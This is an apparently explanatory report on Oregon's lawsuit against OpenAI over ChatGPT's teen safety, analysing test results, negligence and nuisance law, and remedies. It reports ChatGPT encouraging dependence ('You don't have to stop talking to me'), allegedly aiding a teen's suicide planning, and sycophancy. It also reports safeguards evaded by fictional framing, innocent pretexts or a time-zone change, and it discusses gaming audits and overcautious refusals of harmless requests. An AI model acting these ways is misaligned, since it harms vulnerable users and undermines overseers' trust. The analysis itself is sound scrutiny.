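Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the test, before and after the launch. Clinical reviewers judged much of its mental health advice to be sound. In one series of prompts about an eating disorder, it refused to help the user hide the problem, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told them to talk to their mother and see a doctor. It also reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online.

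ChatGPT was less consistent with violent roleplay, which OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid even when it isn't graphic. In one case, it refused to act out a scene with a gun, then continued the scene in the next sentence. In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT deleted the information from its memory but recommended speaking to an adult.

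The results on emotional dependence are closer to the state's claim about ChatGPT's design. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar topics on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT's answers were mostly the same before and after the launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This is evidence that OpenAI did not fully carry out its new rules, but the test could not measure whether any teenager became dependent.

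Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than how long the teenager has been online.

Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode. Teenagers can easily get out of Study Hours, but this is weak evidence of deception because OpenAI says the flexibility is intentional and its help page tells parents that Study Hours do not block access to ChatGPT. By contrast, OpenAI describes Quiet Hours as times when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, but the Institute found that changing the device's time zone gets around them.

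### What simulated teenagers can show

Researchers can't ethically test a chatbot on suicidal teenagers, so they have to pose as them. This works well for checking whether a feature does what a company says it does. If a parent is supposed to get an alert and doesn't, it makes little difference that an adult typed the messages.

The test is less useful for estimating how often real teenagers run into a problem. The Institute chose its 201 prompts to cover a range of conditions, so they are not a sample of what teenagers write. The result does not mean that ChatGPT fails a quarter of all teenagers in crisis. It also can't show how many teenagers were harmed, so the state would need other evidence to establish that.

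Age prediction is especially hard to test by pretending to be a teenager, because the software looks at behaviour. An adult who runs 1,000 prompts in a week for work may not look much like a 13-year-old, whatever they type. Human reviewers deciding on alerts could also suspect that a conversation is a test, though OpenAI did not raise that objection in its replies to Axios and ABC News.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the Institute can't be sure that the teen version caused the differences between results before and after the launch. The Institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another, and it did not test voice conversations. OpenAI could answer many of these questions with its own records, but the Institute says the company has not published data on how well each safety feature works.

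### Other studies behind the lawsuit

The Oregon Department of Justice says in a press release that "multiple studies" have shown ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages, giving them instructions for suicide and writing suicide notes, but it does not name the studies. Megaw confirms that the complaint cites Common Sense Media's testing, but it is unconfirmed which other studies the complaint relies on.

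The description closely resembles *Fake Friend*, research that its publishers say is helping Oregon's case. In that August 2025 test, researchers set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, and ChatGPT wrote three suicide notes for her, addressed to her parents, siblings and friends, according to The Independent. ChatGPT also often gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that when ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could easily get around the refusal by giving an innocent reason for asking.

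That test took place a year before ChatGPT for Teens existed. It can support a claim about what OpenAI should have known in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the current product, which generally refused such requests in the 2026 assessment. The same group's newer report, which found failures in 41% of ChatGPT's responses, came out six days after Oregon sued, too late for the original complaint.

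Common Sense Media had also tested ChatGPT and three other chatbots with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab in November 2025. The chatbots often handled short exchanges well, but their safeguards weakened in longer conversations, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). Education Week (2025) reported that two of the companies objected that the test had not accounted for their teen protections. If this weakness remains, tests that use mostly short exchanges could make ChatGPT look safer than it is for a teenager who talks to it for hours.

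## The claims of negligence and public nuisance

The negligence and public nuisance claims focus more on the harm ChatGPT does than on what OpenAI told parents. To win on either claim, the state has to connect that harm to OpenAI's conduct.

It is unconfirmed whether Oregon has pleaded either claim. The news outlet Portland Focal reported on 18 November 2026 that the complaint includes both, but OPB and Megaw mention only the UTPA. The demand for damages makes Portland Focal's report plausible, because Megaw writes that the state says it has suffered financial harm itself, and governments often rely on negligence or nuisance to recover their own costs. Florida's ten-count suit against OpenAI includes negligence, gross negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

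### What negligence requires in Oregon

Since *Fazzolari v. Portland School District* (1987), a case about an attack on a student at school, Oregon courts have usually asked in negligence cases whether the defendant unreasonably created a foreseeable risk of the kind of harm that occurred. Courts in many other states first ask whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, a question Oregon courts usually skip. In Oregon, a special relationship, such as the one between a doctor and a patient, can change the test.

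To win, Oregon would have to prove four things:

- OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm.
- OpenAI acted unreasonably in view of the risk.
- Its conduct caused the harm.
- The state suffered a loss that the law allows it to recover.

### What OpenAI knew about the risk

The state's best evidence is on foreseeability, because OpenAI received or published several warnings more than a year before Oregon sued:

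- In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable.
- On 25 August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned 11 chatbot companies that they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).
- On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine sued over his death. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most", about safeguards it hoped to improve, Bloomberg Government reported.
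- In September the attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote to OpenAI about the harm to Raine and the lack of effective safeguards, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they monitor their chatbots' effects on children.
- In October OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of planning suicide.

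A plaintiff could quote OpenAI's August blog post, in which the company admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules after many more messages. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night is likely to have long conversations, so the protection could be weakest for the users who most need it.

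In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure, and that its numbers could change.

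OpenAI did not publish a figure for Oregon or for teenagers. If 300,000 people in Oregon used ChatGPT each week, the worldwide rate would mean about 450 people a week. The 300,000 is only an illustration, chosen to fit the state's "hundreds of thousands" of users.

OpenAI knew that many people in danger were talking to ChatGPT, but that does not show that ChatGPT put them in danger. In a 2023 federal survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide during the previous year. Any service that millions of teenagers use will therefore have many suicidal users, even if it did not contribute to their suicidal thoughts.

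#### General and specific warnings

OpenAI could cite *Chapman v. Mayfield* (2015) to argue that knowing about a risk in general is not enough. In that case, a lodge served alcohol to a visibly drunk man who then shot two people at another bar. The Oregon Supreme Court ruled for the lodge because evidence that drunk people sometimes become violent did not show that the lodge should have expected violence from this customer.

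The next year, in *Piazza v. Kellim*, the same court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over a gunman's attack on teenagers outside a Portland nightclub. The plaintiffs had alleged a history of violence around the club.

Oregon's position on suicide and self-harm looks closer to *Piazza*, because OpenAI had received repeated reports of the same kind of harm and had described how its safeguards could fail. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) describes a similar approach in Florida's complaint, which sets the history of ChatGPT's release and management alongside tragedies in which people had used it.

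Claims over violence against other people are harder to win. Few users attack anyone, so evidence about users in general resembles the evidence that failed in *Chapman*. A plaintiff has a much stronger case if OpenAI had a warning about a particular user.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an attacker killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then shot and killed several people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She injured around two dozen others. Families sued OpenAI on 29 April.

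OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports allegations from a complaint filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker gravely injured. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. A safety team reviewed the conversations and urged managers to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. The attacker then opened a second account and continued talking to ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI failed to act on that too. OpenAI could dispute these allegations at trial.

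OpenAI has said it considered calling the police in 2025 but decided the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Some threshold is necessary because novelists, hunters and frightened students all write about guns, and a company that reported every such conversation would send police to the homes of many harmless people. A court would need to know what the attacker wrote, how many similar accounts the team reviewed, and how often it recommended a referral.

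But the families allege much more than an automated flag. If employees whose job was to assess threats read the conversations and recommended contacting the authorities, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen violence. The second account is also a problem for OpenAI, because deactivating an account does little if the user can open another.

OpenAI might object that it had no duty to protect strangers from one of its users, since American courts are reluctant to hold a bystander liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime. The families answer that OpenAI was not a bystander, alleging that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the events.

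A stalking victim suing as Jane Doe has made a related claim under California law. She says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police later arrested the user, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies.

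Neither case took place in Oregon, and British Columbia has brought its own suit. But Oregon could use both cases as evidence that OpenAI could identify dangerous conversations and had people who could decide how to respond.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* has separate negligence counts for defective design and failure to warn.

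The parents say that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to help write a note. According to the family, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* quotes the parents' argument that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever Adam expressed.

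OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he had suffered recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

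According to Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says that Adam looked for advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, and that he got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It also says he told the chatbot that he had reached out to his family and they had ignored him. The article also reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT itself told Adam it could discuss the subject for fiction. If they prove that, OpenAI's argument that he tricked the chatbot would be much weaker.

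ChatGPT referred Adam to help 100 times, which makes it harder to argue that it simply pushed him towards suicide. But the referrals also show that the software had detected the danger, so the parents can ask why OpenAI did nothing else.

Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse, citing its parental consent rule and its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This is a weak argument on foreseeability, because a company can foresee that teenagers will break a rule against discussing suicide with a chatbot. OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations.

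### What a careful company would have done

A foreseeable risk does not make a company negligent if it took reasonable precautions. The state would have to name the precautions that OpenAI should have taken and show that their benefits would have outweighed the burden of taking them.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to refuse certain requests automatically, including some about copyrighted material, and could shut down conversations that crossed a danger threshold, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI AI product liability lawsuit*. They contrast ChatGPT's firm protection of copyright with its weaker response to a suicidal teenager. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they added that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on suicide before Adam died, replacing an instruction to refuse with one to keep the conversation going.

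OpenAI has a reasonable reply to that last allegation. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal may feel rejected and may not go on to confide in a person. Ending the conversation could leave a teenager alone in a crisis. Reporting every case to the police also has drawbacks. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

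Some precautions have almost no downside, though. ChatGPT can name a crisis hotline and continue the conversation, but in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests it usually didn't name one. The state could build a stronger case on the failure to name a hotline than on a general complaint that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation.

OpenAI's own testing also suggests that better answers were possible. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Oregon's rules of evidence limit how the state can use this improvement. A plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, but can use one to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Companies would have a reason to put off repairs if juries could treat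 them as proof of earlier carelessness.

A claim can also rest on a duty to warn. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT's human-like design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support, and that the company failed to warn them. They also object that ChatGPT gathered detailed information about Shamblin's suicidal thoughts while validating them. A crisis counsellor with the same information would be expected to become more cautious.

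### Does the design create emotional dependence?

Oregon alleges that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children dependent. Florida's lawsuit adds a motive, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking because more use brings more training data and a higher market value, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

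ChatGPT talks like a person. It uses "I", expresses sympathy and can remember earlier conversations. It also tends to agree with its user, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can cause this, because companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A lonely teenager might therefore find ChatGPT easier company than friends, who get bored or argue, and spend less time with those friends.

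OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, it said that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because other tests and early users' reactions were positive. This is good evidence that OpenAI's training choices can make ChatGPT more agreeable, but not that the company wanted users to become dependent.

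Experiments support the next step, that people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again, though wanting to use a product again is much weaker than depending on it emotionally.

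The most direct test is a trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The comparison that the researchers controlled helps the state less, because the expressive voice, the most human-like version, did not make people more dependent than text did.

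A companion study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. OpenAI can cite that result as evidence that most people don't become attached. The state can answer that even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

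Chatbots can also help lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person did. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is weak evidence because the students had chosen the product and were reporting on themselves, but a court weighing the design would have to consider benefits as well as harms.

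All of these studies involved adults. Teenagers may be more easily influenced, and the state will probably call experts to say so, but it can't point to a comparable trial in which researchers randomly assigned teenagers to a more or less human-like ChatGPT. The evidence that agreeable design encourages use is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes teenagers dependent and that the dependence leads to self-harm.

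### Did ChatGPT cause the harm?

Oregon courts usually apply a "but-for" test, which the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Joshi v. Providence Health System* (2006). The plaintiff has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's negligence. ChatGPT does not have to be the only cause, because a death can have several but-for causes.

Causation depends on what would have happened if ChatGPT had been more careful, not only on what would have happened without a chatbot. In the Raine case, Adam's parents would have to show that he would probably have survived if ChatGPT had stopped discussing suicide plans and OpenAI had alerted them. OpenAI would reply that he was already suicidal and was using other sources. A jury could not know for certain what would have happened, so it would have to rely on the chat logs, the timing and psychiatrists' testimony.

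#### Prior vulnerability

OpenAI can cite a user's earlier suicidal thoughts to argue that the death would have happened anyway, but not to argue that a fragile person deserves less protection. Under a long-standing rule, a negligent defendant is responsible for the harm it causes even if a healthier person would have been unhurt.

How useful the argument is depends on the details. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts for three years without acting on them, and began to plan only after months of conversations with ChatGPT, the history could support either side, because it shows that the teenager was already at risk but also that the risk may have grown during those months. The stronger the evidence that OpenAI could see the teenager's vulnerability, the more it also helps the state argue that the harm was foreseeable.

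#### Another person's decision to commit violence

In a shooting, someone other than OpenAI decides to kill, and the Oregon precedent that most helps the company on this point is *Buchler v. Oregon Corrections Division* (1993). A supervisor left the keys in the ignition of a van, and a prisoner on a work crew escaped in it, then shot two people with a stolen gun. The Oregon Supreme Court held that merely making a crime easier did not make the state liable when someone else's intentional violence caused the harm.

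The state would have a better argument if ChatGPT had encouraged an attack, helped to plan it over many conversations, or reinforced a delusion that led to it than if it had only answered a factual question about guns. It also matters whether there was a specific warning. The supervisor in *Buchler* had no particular reason to expect a shooting, but the Tumbler Ridge families say that OpenAI's own staff saw the danger.

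They would still have to prove that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. That depends on what officers could lawfully have done eight months earlier, whether the attacker could have obtained guns anyway, and whether the police would have kept watching her. Safety staff may have been right to recommend a referral even if it would not have prevented the attack.

#### Proving it for a whole state

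Plaintiffs in individual cases can at least use a chat log as evidence. No single incident in Oregon prompted the state's suit, so a court would need a way to estimate how much self-harm, disordered eating or violence among young Oregonians would not have occurred with a safer ChatGPT.

A good way to test whether ChatGPT harmed teenagers would be to use OpenAI's records to compare similar users who had different versions of it. If teenagers on a version that reliably named a hotline had fewer crises than similar teenagers on one that didn't, that would be evidence of harm from the missing safeguard. The state could also compare young people's hospital visits before and after ChatGPT became popular, but social media, changes in mental health care and the end of the pandemic affect those numbers too. Counting harmful answers or suicidal users would not be enough, because many teenagers ignore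 harmful answers and many suicidal users were suicidal before they used ChatGPT.

### Whose loss is it?

News reports differ on who suffered the loss, which matters in negligence. OPB says the state wants OpenAI to compensate Oregonians, while Megaw says the state claims financial harm of its own.

If a teenager is hospitalised after self-harm, the teenager suffers the injury. The state may have paid for an ambulance, treatment or counselling, but its loss is purely financial. The Oregon Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Groce* (1987) that people are ordinarily not liable for negligently causing a stranger's purely economic loss. They can be liable if they had a special responsibility to protect the plaintiff's finances, as some professionals do for their clients. OpenAI does not seem to have such a relationship with the state of Oregon.

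This could defeat the state's negligence claim even if the state proved all its allegations about ChatGPT's design. A public nuisance claim might avoid this problem, because the state would be suing over a right that belongs to the public as a whole.

### How public nuisance works

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. A polluted river may harm thousands of people, but none of them enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, so the government sues on everyone's behalf. It can ask the court to order the defendant to abate the nuisance, meaning end it or pay to fix it.

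In a public nuisance claim, Oregon would probably name the health and safety of the state's children as the public right at stake. Nuisance in Oregon describes a type of harm, so the state would still have to show that OpenAI acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, or carried on an abnormally dangerous activity. It would also have to prove causation, but it could focus on a widespread condition instead of proving each teenager's injury.

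#### The opioid cases

States and local governments brought public nuisance claims against makers and sellers of opioid painkillers because other claims worked badly. Companies could blame individual patients for misusing the drugs, and it was hard to trace one person's addiction to one manufacturer. A nuisance claim let governments treat addiction as a single public health problem and seek money for treatment. Opioid companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion in total, so in many of those cases courts never decided whether the theory was legally sound.

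Governments sometimes lost the cases that courts did decide. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of a lawful product. The court reasoned that the harm was to individual patients, not to a shared public right, and that the company did not control the pills once it had sold them. It also worried that manufacturers of almost anything harmful could face unlimited liability. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected two counties' claims against pharmacies on the narrower ground that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished that kind of nuisance claim.

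Other courts have been more willing to accept nuisance claims. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Merely making or selling the paint would not have made them liable. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed school districts to pursue nuisance claims against social media companies over harm to students' mental health, but did not decide whether the companies were liable.

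#### Would it work against ChatGPT?

The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the nuisance claim an unusual approach that could set a precedent for regulating chatbots. Some of the objections that succeeded in Oklahoma are weaker here. A drug company can't change a pill it has already sold, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls. It can change ChatGPT's behaviour for every user and close accounts, so it would be able to abate the nuisance if a court found one.

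The objection about public rights is more serious. A teenager's conversation with a chatbot is private, and an answer that harms one user does not obstruct anything the public shares, as polluting a river does. The state can reply that thousands of private harms add up to a public health problem. But the Oklahoma court rejected much the same argument about addiction, and if that argument were always enough, most widely used dangerous products would be public nuisances. The California paint decision suggests a narrower argument, that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT to families while knowing it was unsafe for children. This argument would rely heavily on the same evidence as the UTPA claim, including evidence that OpenAI's violations were wilful.

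Oregon has brought a public nuisance claim before, when it sued Monsanto in the Multnomah County court in 2018 over pollution from PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that the company had made for decades. Monsanto settled in 2022 for $698 million. That case involved contaminated land and water, which fit the traditional definition of public nuisance much better than a chatbot does. The Oregon Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether selling or distributing a product can be a public nuisance, so the trial judge would have little Oregon precedent to follow. OpenAI could also argue that federal immunity or free-speech law blocks both the nuisance and negligence claims.

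## The money and the court orders Oregon wants

Oregon wants damages, civil penalties and an injunction. Each has its own legal test, so the state could win one and lose the others. For example, a judge who found that OpenAI had made an honest mistake in describing its parental alerts could order the company to correct the description without making it pay anything.

| Remedy | Likely legal basis | What the state would have to prove |
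|---|---|---|
| Injunction | ORS 646.632 | OpenAI violated the UTPA |
| Civil penalties | ORS 646.642 | OpenAI violated the UTPA wilfully |
| At least $2.035 billion in damages | Unconfirmed; possibly negligence, public nuisance or ORS 646.636 | Someone suffered a loss, and OpenAI's conduct caused it |

The state may also want its legal fees, though press reports don't mention them. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *ORS 646.642*, lets the court award fees to whichever side wins, so Oregon could have to pay OpenAI's legal fees if it loses.

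The damages are the hardest remedy to match to a law. Under 646.636, a court can restore money or property that people lost through an unlawful practice, which for ChatGPT would mostly mean subscription fees. A standard paid plan costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. To reach $2.035 billion, OpenAI would have to refund about 8.5 million annual subscriptions, about twice Oregon's population.

Consumers can claim damages under a different section of the UTPA, but that section probably doesn't cover the harms in this case. When women sued a manufacturer under it, saying its contraceptive devices had made them infertile, a federal court ruled that the section gives no remedy for personal injuries, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations*. The ruling was about private lawsuits, but it suggests that the UTPA is a poor way to seek compensation for self-harm or eating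 disorders.

If Oregon has sued only under the UTPA, OpenAI has a good argument for striking out most of the damages claim. Negligence and public nuisance claims would give Oregon another way to seek damages, but it would then have to prove causation for the whole state.

### What the $2.035 billion represents

Press reports conflict on what the $2.035 billion covers. OPB and Megaw both describe it as the minimum the state wants in damages, and Megaw adds that the state wants civil penalties separately. But Rayfield has reportedly linked the estimate to the number of children who use ChatGPT and the penalties associated with them. If that unconfirmed explanation is right, at least part of the figure is penalties rather than damages.

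The Oregon Department of Justice's press release calls the case a "$2.035 billion legal action", which could mean either. Neither OPB nor Megaw describes a calculation, so whether the complaint contains one is also unconfirmed.

At the maximum penalty of $25,000, $2.035 billion equals exactly 81,400 violations. Oregon could have reached the total by multiplying the penalty by an estimate of teenage ChatGPT users, since 81,400 is a plausible number in a state with roughly 250,000 residents aged 13 to 17. The exact division doesn't show that it did, because any whole number of millions divides evenly by 25,000.

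Both accounts could be partly right. The state could have used the number of child users to estimate its costs as well as the penalties, and Rayfield could have been talking about both. For now, the damages account has better support because two news outlets that describe the complaint agree on it.

If the figure is a penalty estimate, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, but it does have to prove that the violations were wilful. Calling such an estimate a minimum would also be odd, because $25,000 is the most a court can impose for each violation.

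If the figure is damages, it comes to $8,140 for every Oregonian aged 13 to 17, including those who have never used ChatGPT. Megaw reports that the state expects to spend more to address the alleged harm, so the total may include future spending on things like treatment and prevention. The state would need to show what it has spent and will have to spend, and how much of that is due to ChatGPT. The total would be a very large sum to attribute to one product, about 16 times what Oregon received from Meta.

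Oregon's rules of civil procedure require a plaintiff who wants money to state the amount in the complaint, so the state had to name a figure before obtaining any of OpenAI's records through discovery. It can ask to amend the figure later. It could also ask later to add punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, since Oregon law doesn't allow a plaintiff to request them in its first complaint.

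### How a court might count violations

Under 646.642, the court sets a penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. The section doesn't define what counts as one violation, and how violations are counted could affect the total far more than the size of each penalty.

Suppose that 50,000 children in Oregon used ChatGPT, OpenAI published four misleading statements about the children's safety, and each child had ten conversations in which a promised protection failed. These numbers are invented. The $500 column shows the result if a judge chose a penalty far below the maximum.

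| What counts as one violation | Violations | At $25,000 each | At $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 4 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Each child | 50,000 | $1.25 billion | $25 million |
| Each statement, for each child | 200,000 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Each conversation | 500,000 | $12.5 billion | $250 million |

OpenAI would argue that violations should be counted by statement, not by reader. The main deception provision forbids a representation, and a sentence published on a company's website is arguably one representation, however many people read it. But this method would make the penalty trivial for a company with a large audience, and the state could reply that OpenAI repeated the representation to each family that signed up.

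Counting each conversation as a violation fits a deception claim poorly, because a missed alert is a failure of the service rather than a new statement about it. The count might fit an unconscionability claim better, because that claim is about how the product treats children. But the statute, as published in Justia's *2025 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2025), forbids "any unconscionable tactic", and OpenAI could argue that a design choice is one tactic even if it affects every user.

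A California case shows how penalties for each violation can add up. In 2020 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted roughly 275,000 violations, most of them individual pieces of marketing material, and charged $1,250 for each, half the state's maximum. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022 because the judge had also counted conversations with sales staff, and the state had no evidence of what the staff had said in them.

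That reasoning would not bind an Oregon court, but it would make counting conversations risky without OpenAI's chat logs. The state would need to show what happened in those conversations or persuade the court to accept an estimate from a sample. The count would also leave out any violations from before OpenAI had reason to know it was breaking the law.

OpenAI could also face penalties after the case ends. The $25,000 maximum applies again to each wilful violation of an injunction, and the court that issued the injunction keeps the power to impose the penalty. If OpenAI settled by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, breaking it would carry the same maximum, according to Public.Law.

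### What the injunction would require

Megaw reports that the state wants stronger age checks, protection against harmful interactions, clearer information about risks, and parental controls and alerts that work as promised. The judge would have to turn these into detailed instructions, because an Oregon injunction must be specific enough for the defendant to know what to do. An order to make age checks "stronger", for example, would leave the two sides arguing about whether a small improvement was enough.

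OpenAI could object that some of these changes go beyond correcting a misleading statement. The state would have a stronger case for them if it also proved that ChatGPT's design was unconscionable or a public nuisance.

#### Stronger age checks

Age-prediction software typically scores how likely each account's user is to be under 18, and the company chooses the score at which it moves someone to the teen version. Lowering that threshold catches more teenagers but also more adults who behave like them, such as teachers preparing lessons.

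In a hypothetical group of 500,000 accounts registered to adults, teenagers who gave false birth dates use 20,000. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates of OpenAI's accuracy.

| Setting | Share of teenagers caught | Teenagers missed | Share of adults misclassified | Adults misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 8,000 | 1% | 4,800 |
| Strict | 90% | 2,000 | 8% | 38,400 |
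| Very strict | 97% | 600 | 20% | 96,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting protects another 6,000 teenagers and misclassifies another 33,600 adults, or between five and six adults per teenager. The next step protects only 1,400 more teenagers and misclassifies 57,600 more adults, or about 41 per teenager. Adults so outnumber teenagers in this group that even a small error rate affects many adults. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but with any given software OpenAI can reduce one only by increasing the other.

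A misclassified adult loses access to some content until they prove their age by sending Persona a selfie. On the very strict setting, 96,000 adults would have to do this or accept the teen version. Age estimates from a face are often off by a few years, so people who have just turned 18 may also need to show an identity document.

Collecting identity documents to check ages puts users' privacy at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had broken into a supplier's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A further risk is that people who tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and suicidal thoughts may stop if they have to prove who they are. The injunction could reduce both risks by requiring the verification company to tell OpenAI only whether the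 person is an adult, and then to delete the image.

To measure compliance, the court would need accounts whose users' true ages are known. An independent auditor could recruit families and adults, then report how many teenagers OpenAI's age-prediction system missed, how many adults it mistook for teenagers and how long it took. The auditor would have to publish both error rates, since OpenAI could catch every teenager by treating every user as a teenager. The order should also set a time limit, because age prediction can take two weeks, and a 13-year-old could be using the adult version during that time.

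#### Protection from harmful conversations

A court could measure this with a fixed set of test prompts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT would have had to offer a crisis or medical resource in about 42 more of its 201 answers to meet the Institute's 95% standard.

A single test with 201 prompts is too small to enforce a 95% requirement fairly. A chatbot that offers help 95% of the time would usually score between 92% and 98%, and would fail about half the time by chance. The court could require several thousand prompts or allow a margin of error. The auditor would also have to keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly, or OpenAI could train ChatGPT to pass the test without making it safer in other conversations. Some tests should be long conversations, because the safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

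Stricter protection would lead ChatGPT to refuse more harmless requests. A teenager might want help with an essay on the opioid crisis, or advice on supporting a friend with an eating disorder, and an overly cautious chatbot could refuse both. The auditor should run a second set of prompts, all harmless, on the same subjects and count how often ChatGPT refuses. Without that check, the easiest way for OpenAI to comply would be to stop ChatGPT from discussing these subjects with teenagers, including those who have nobody else to ask.

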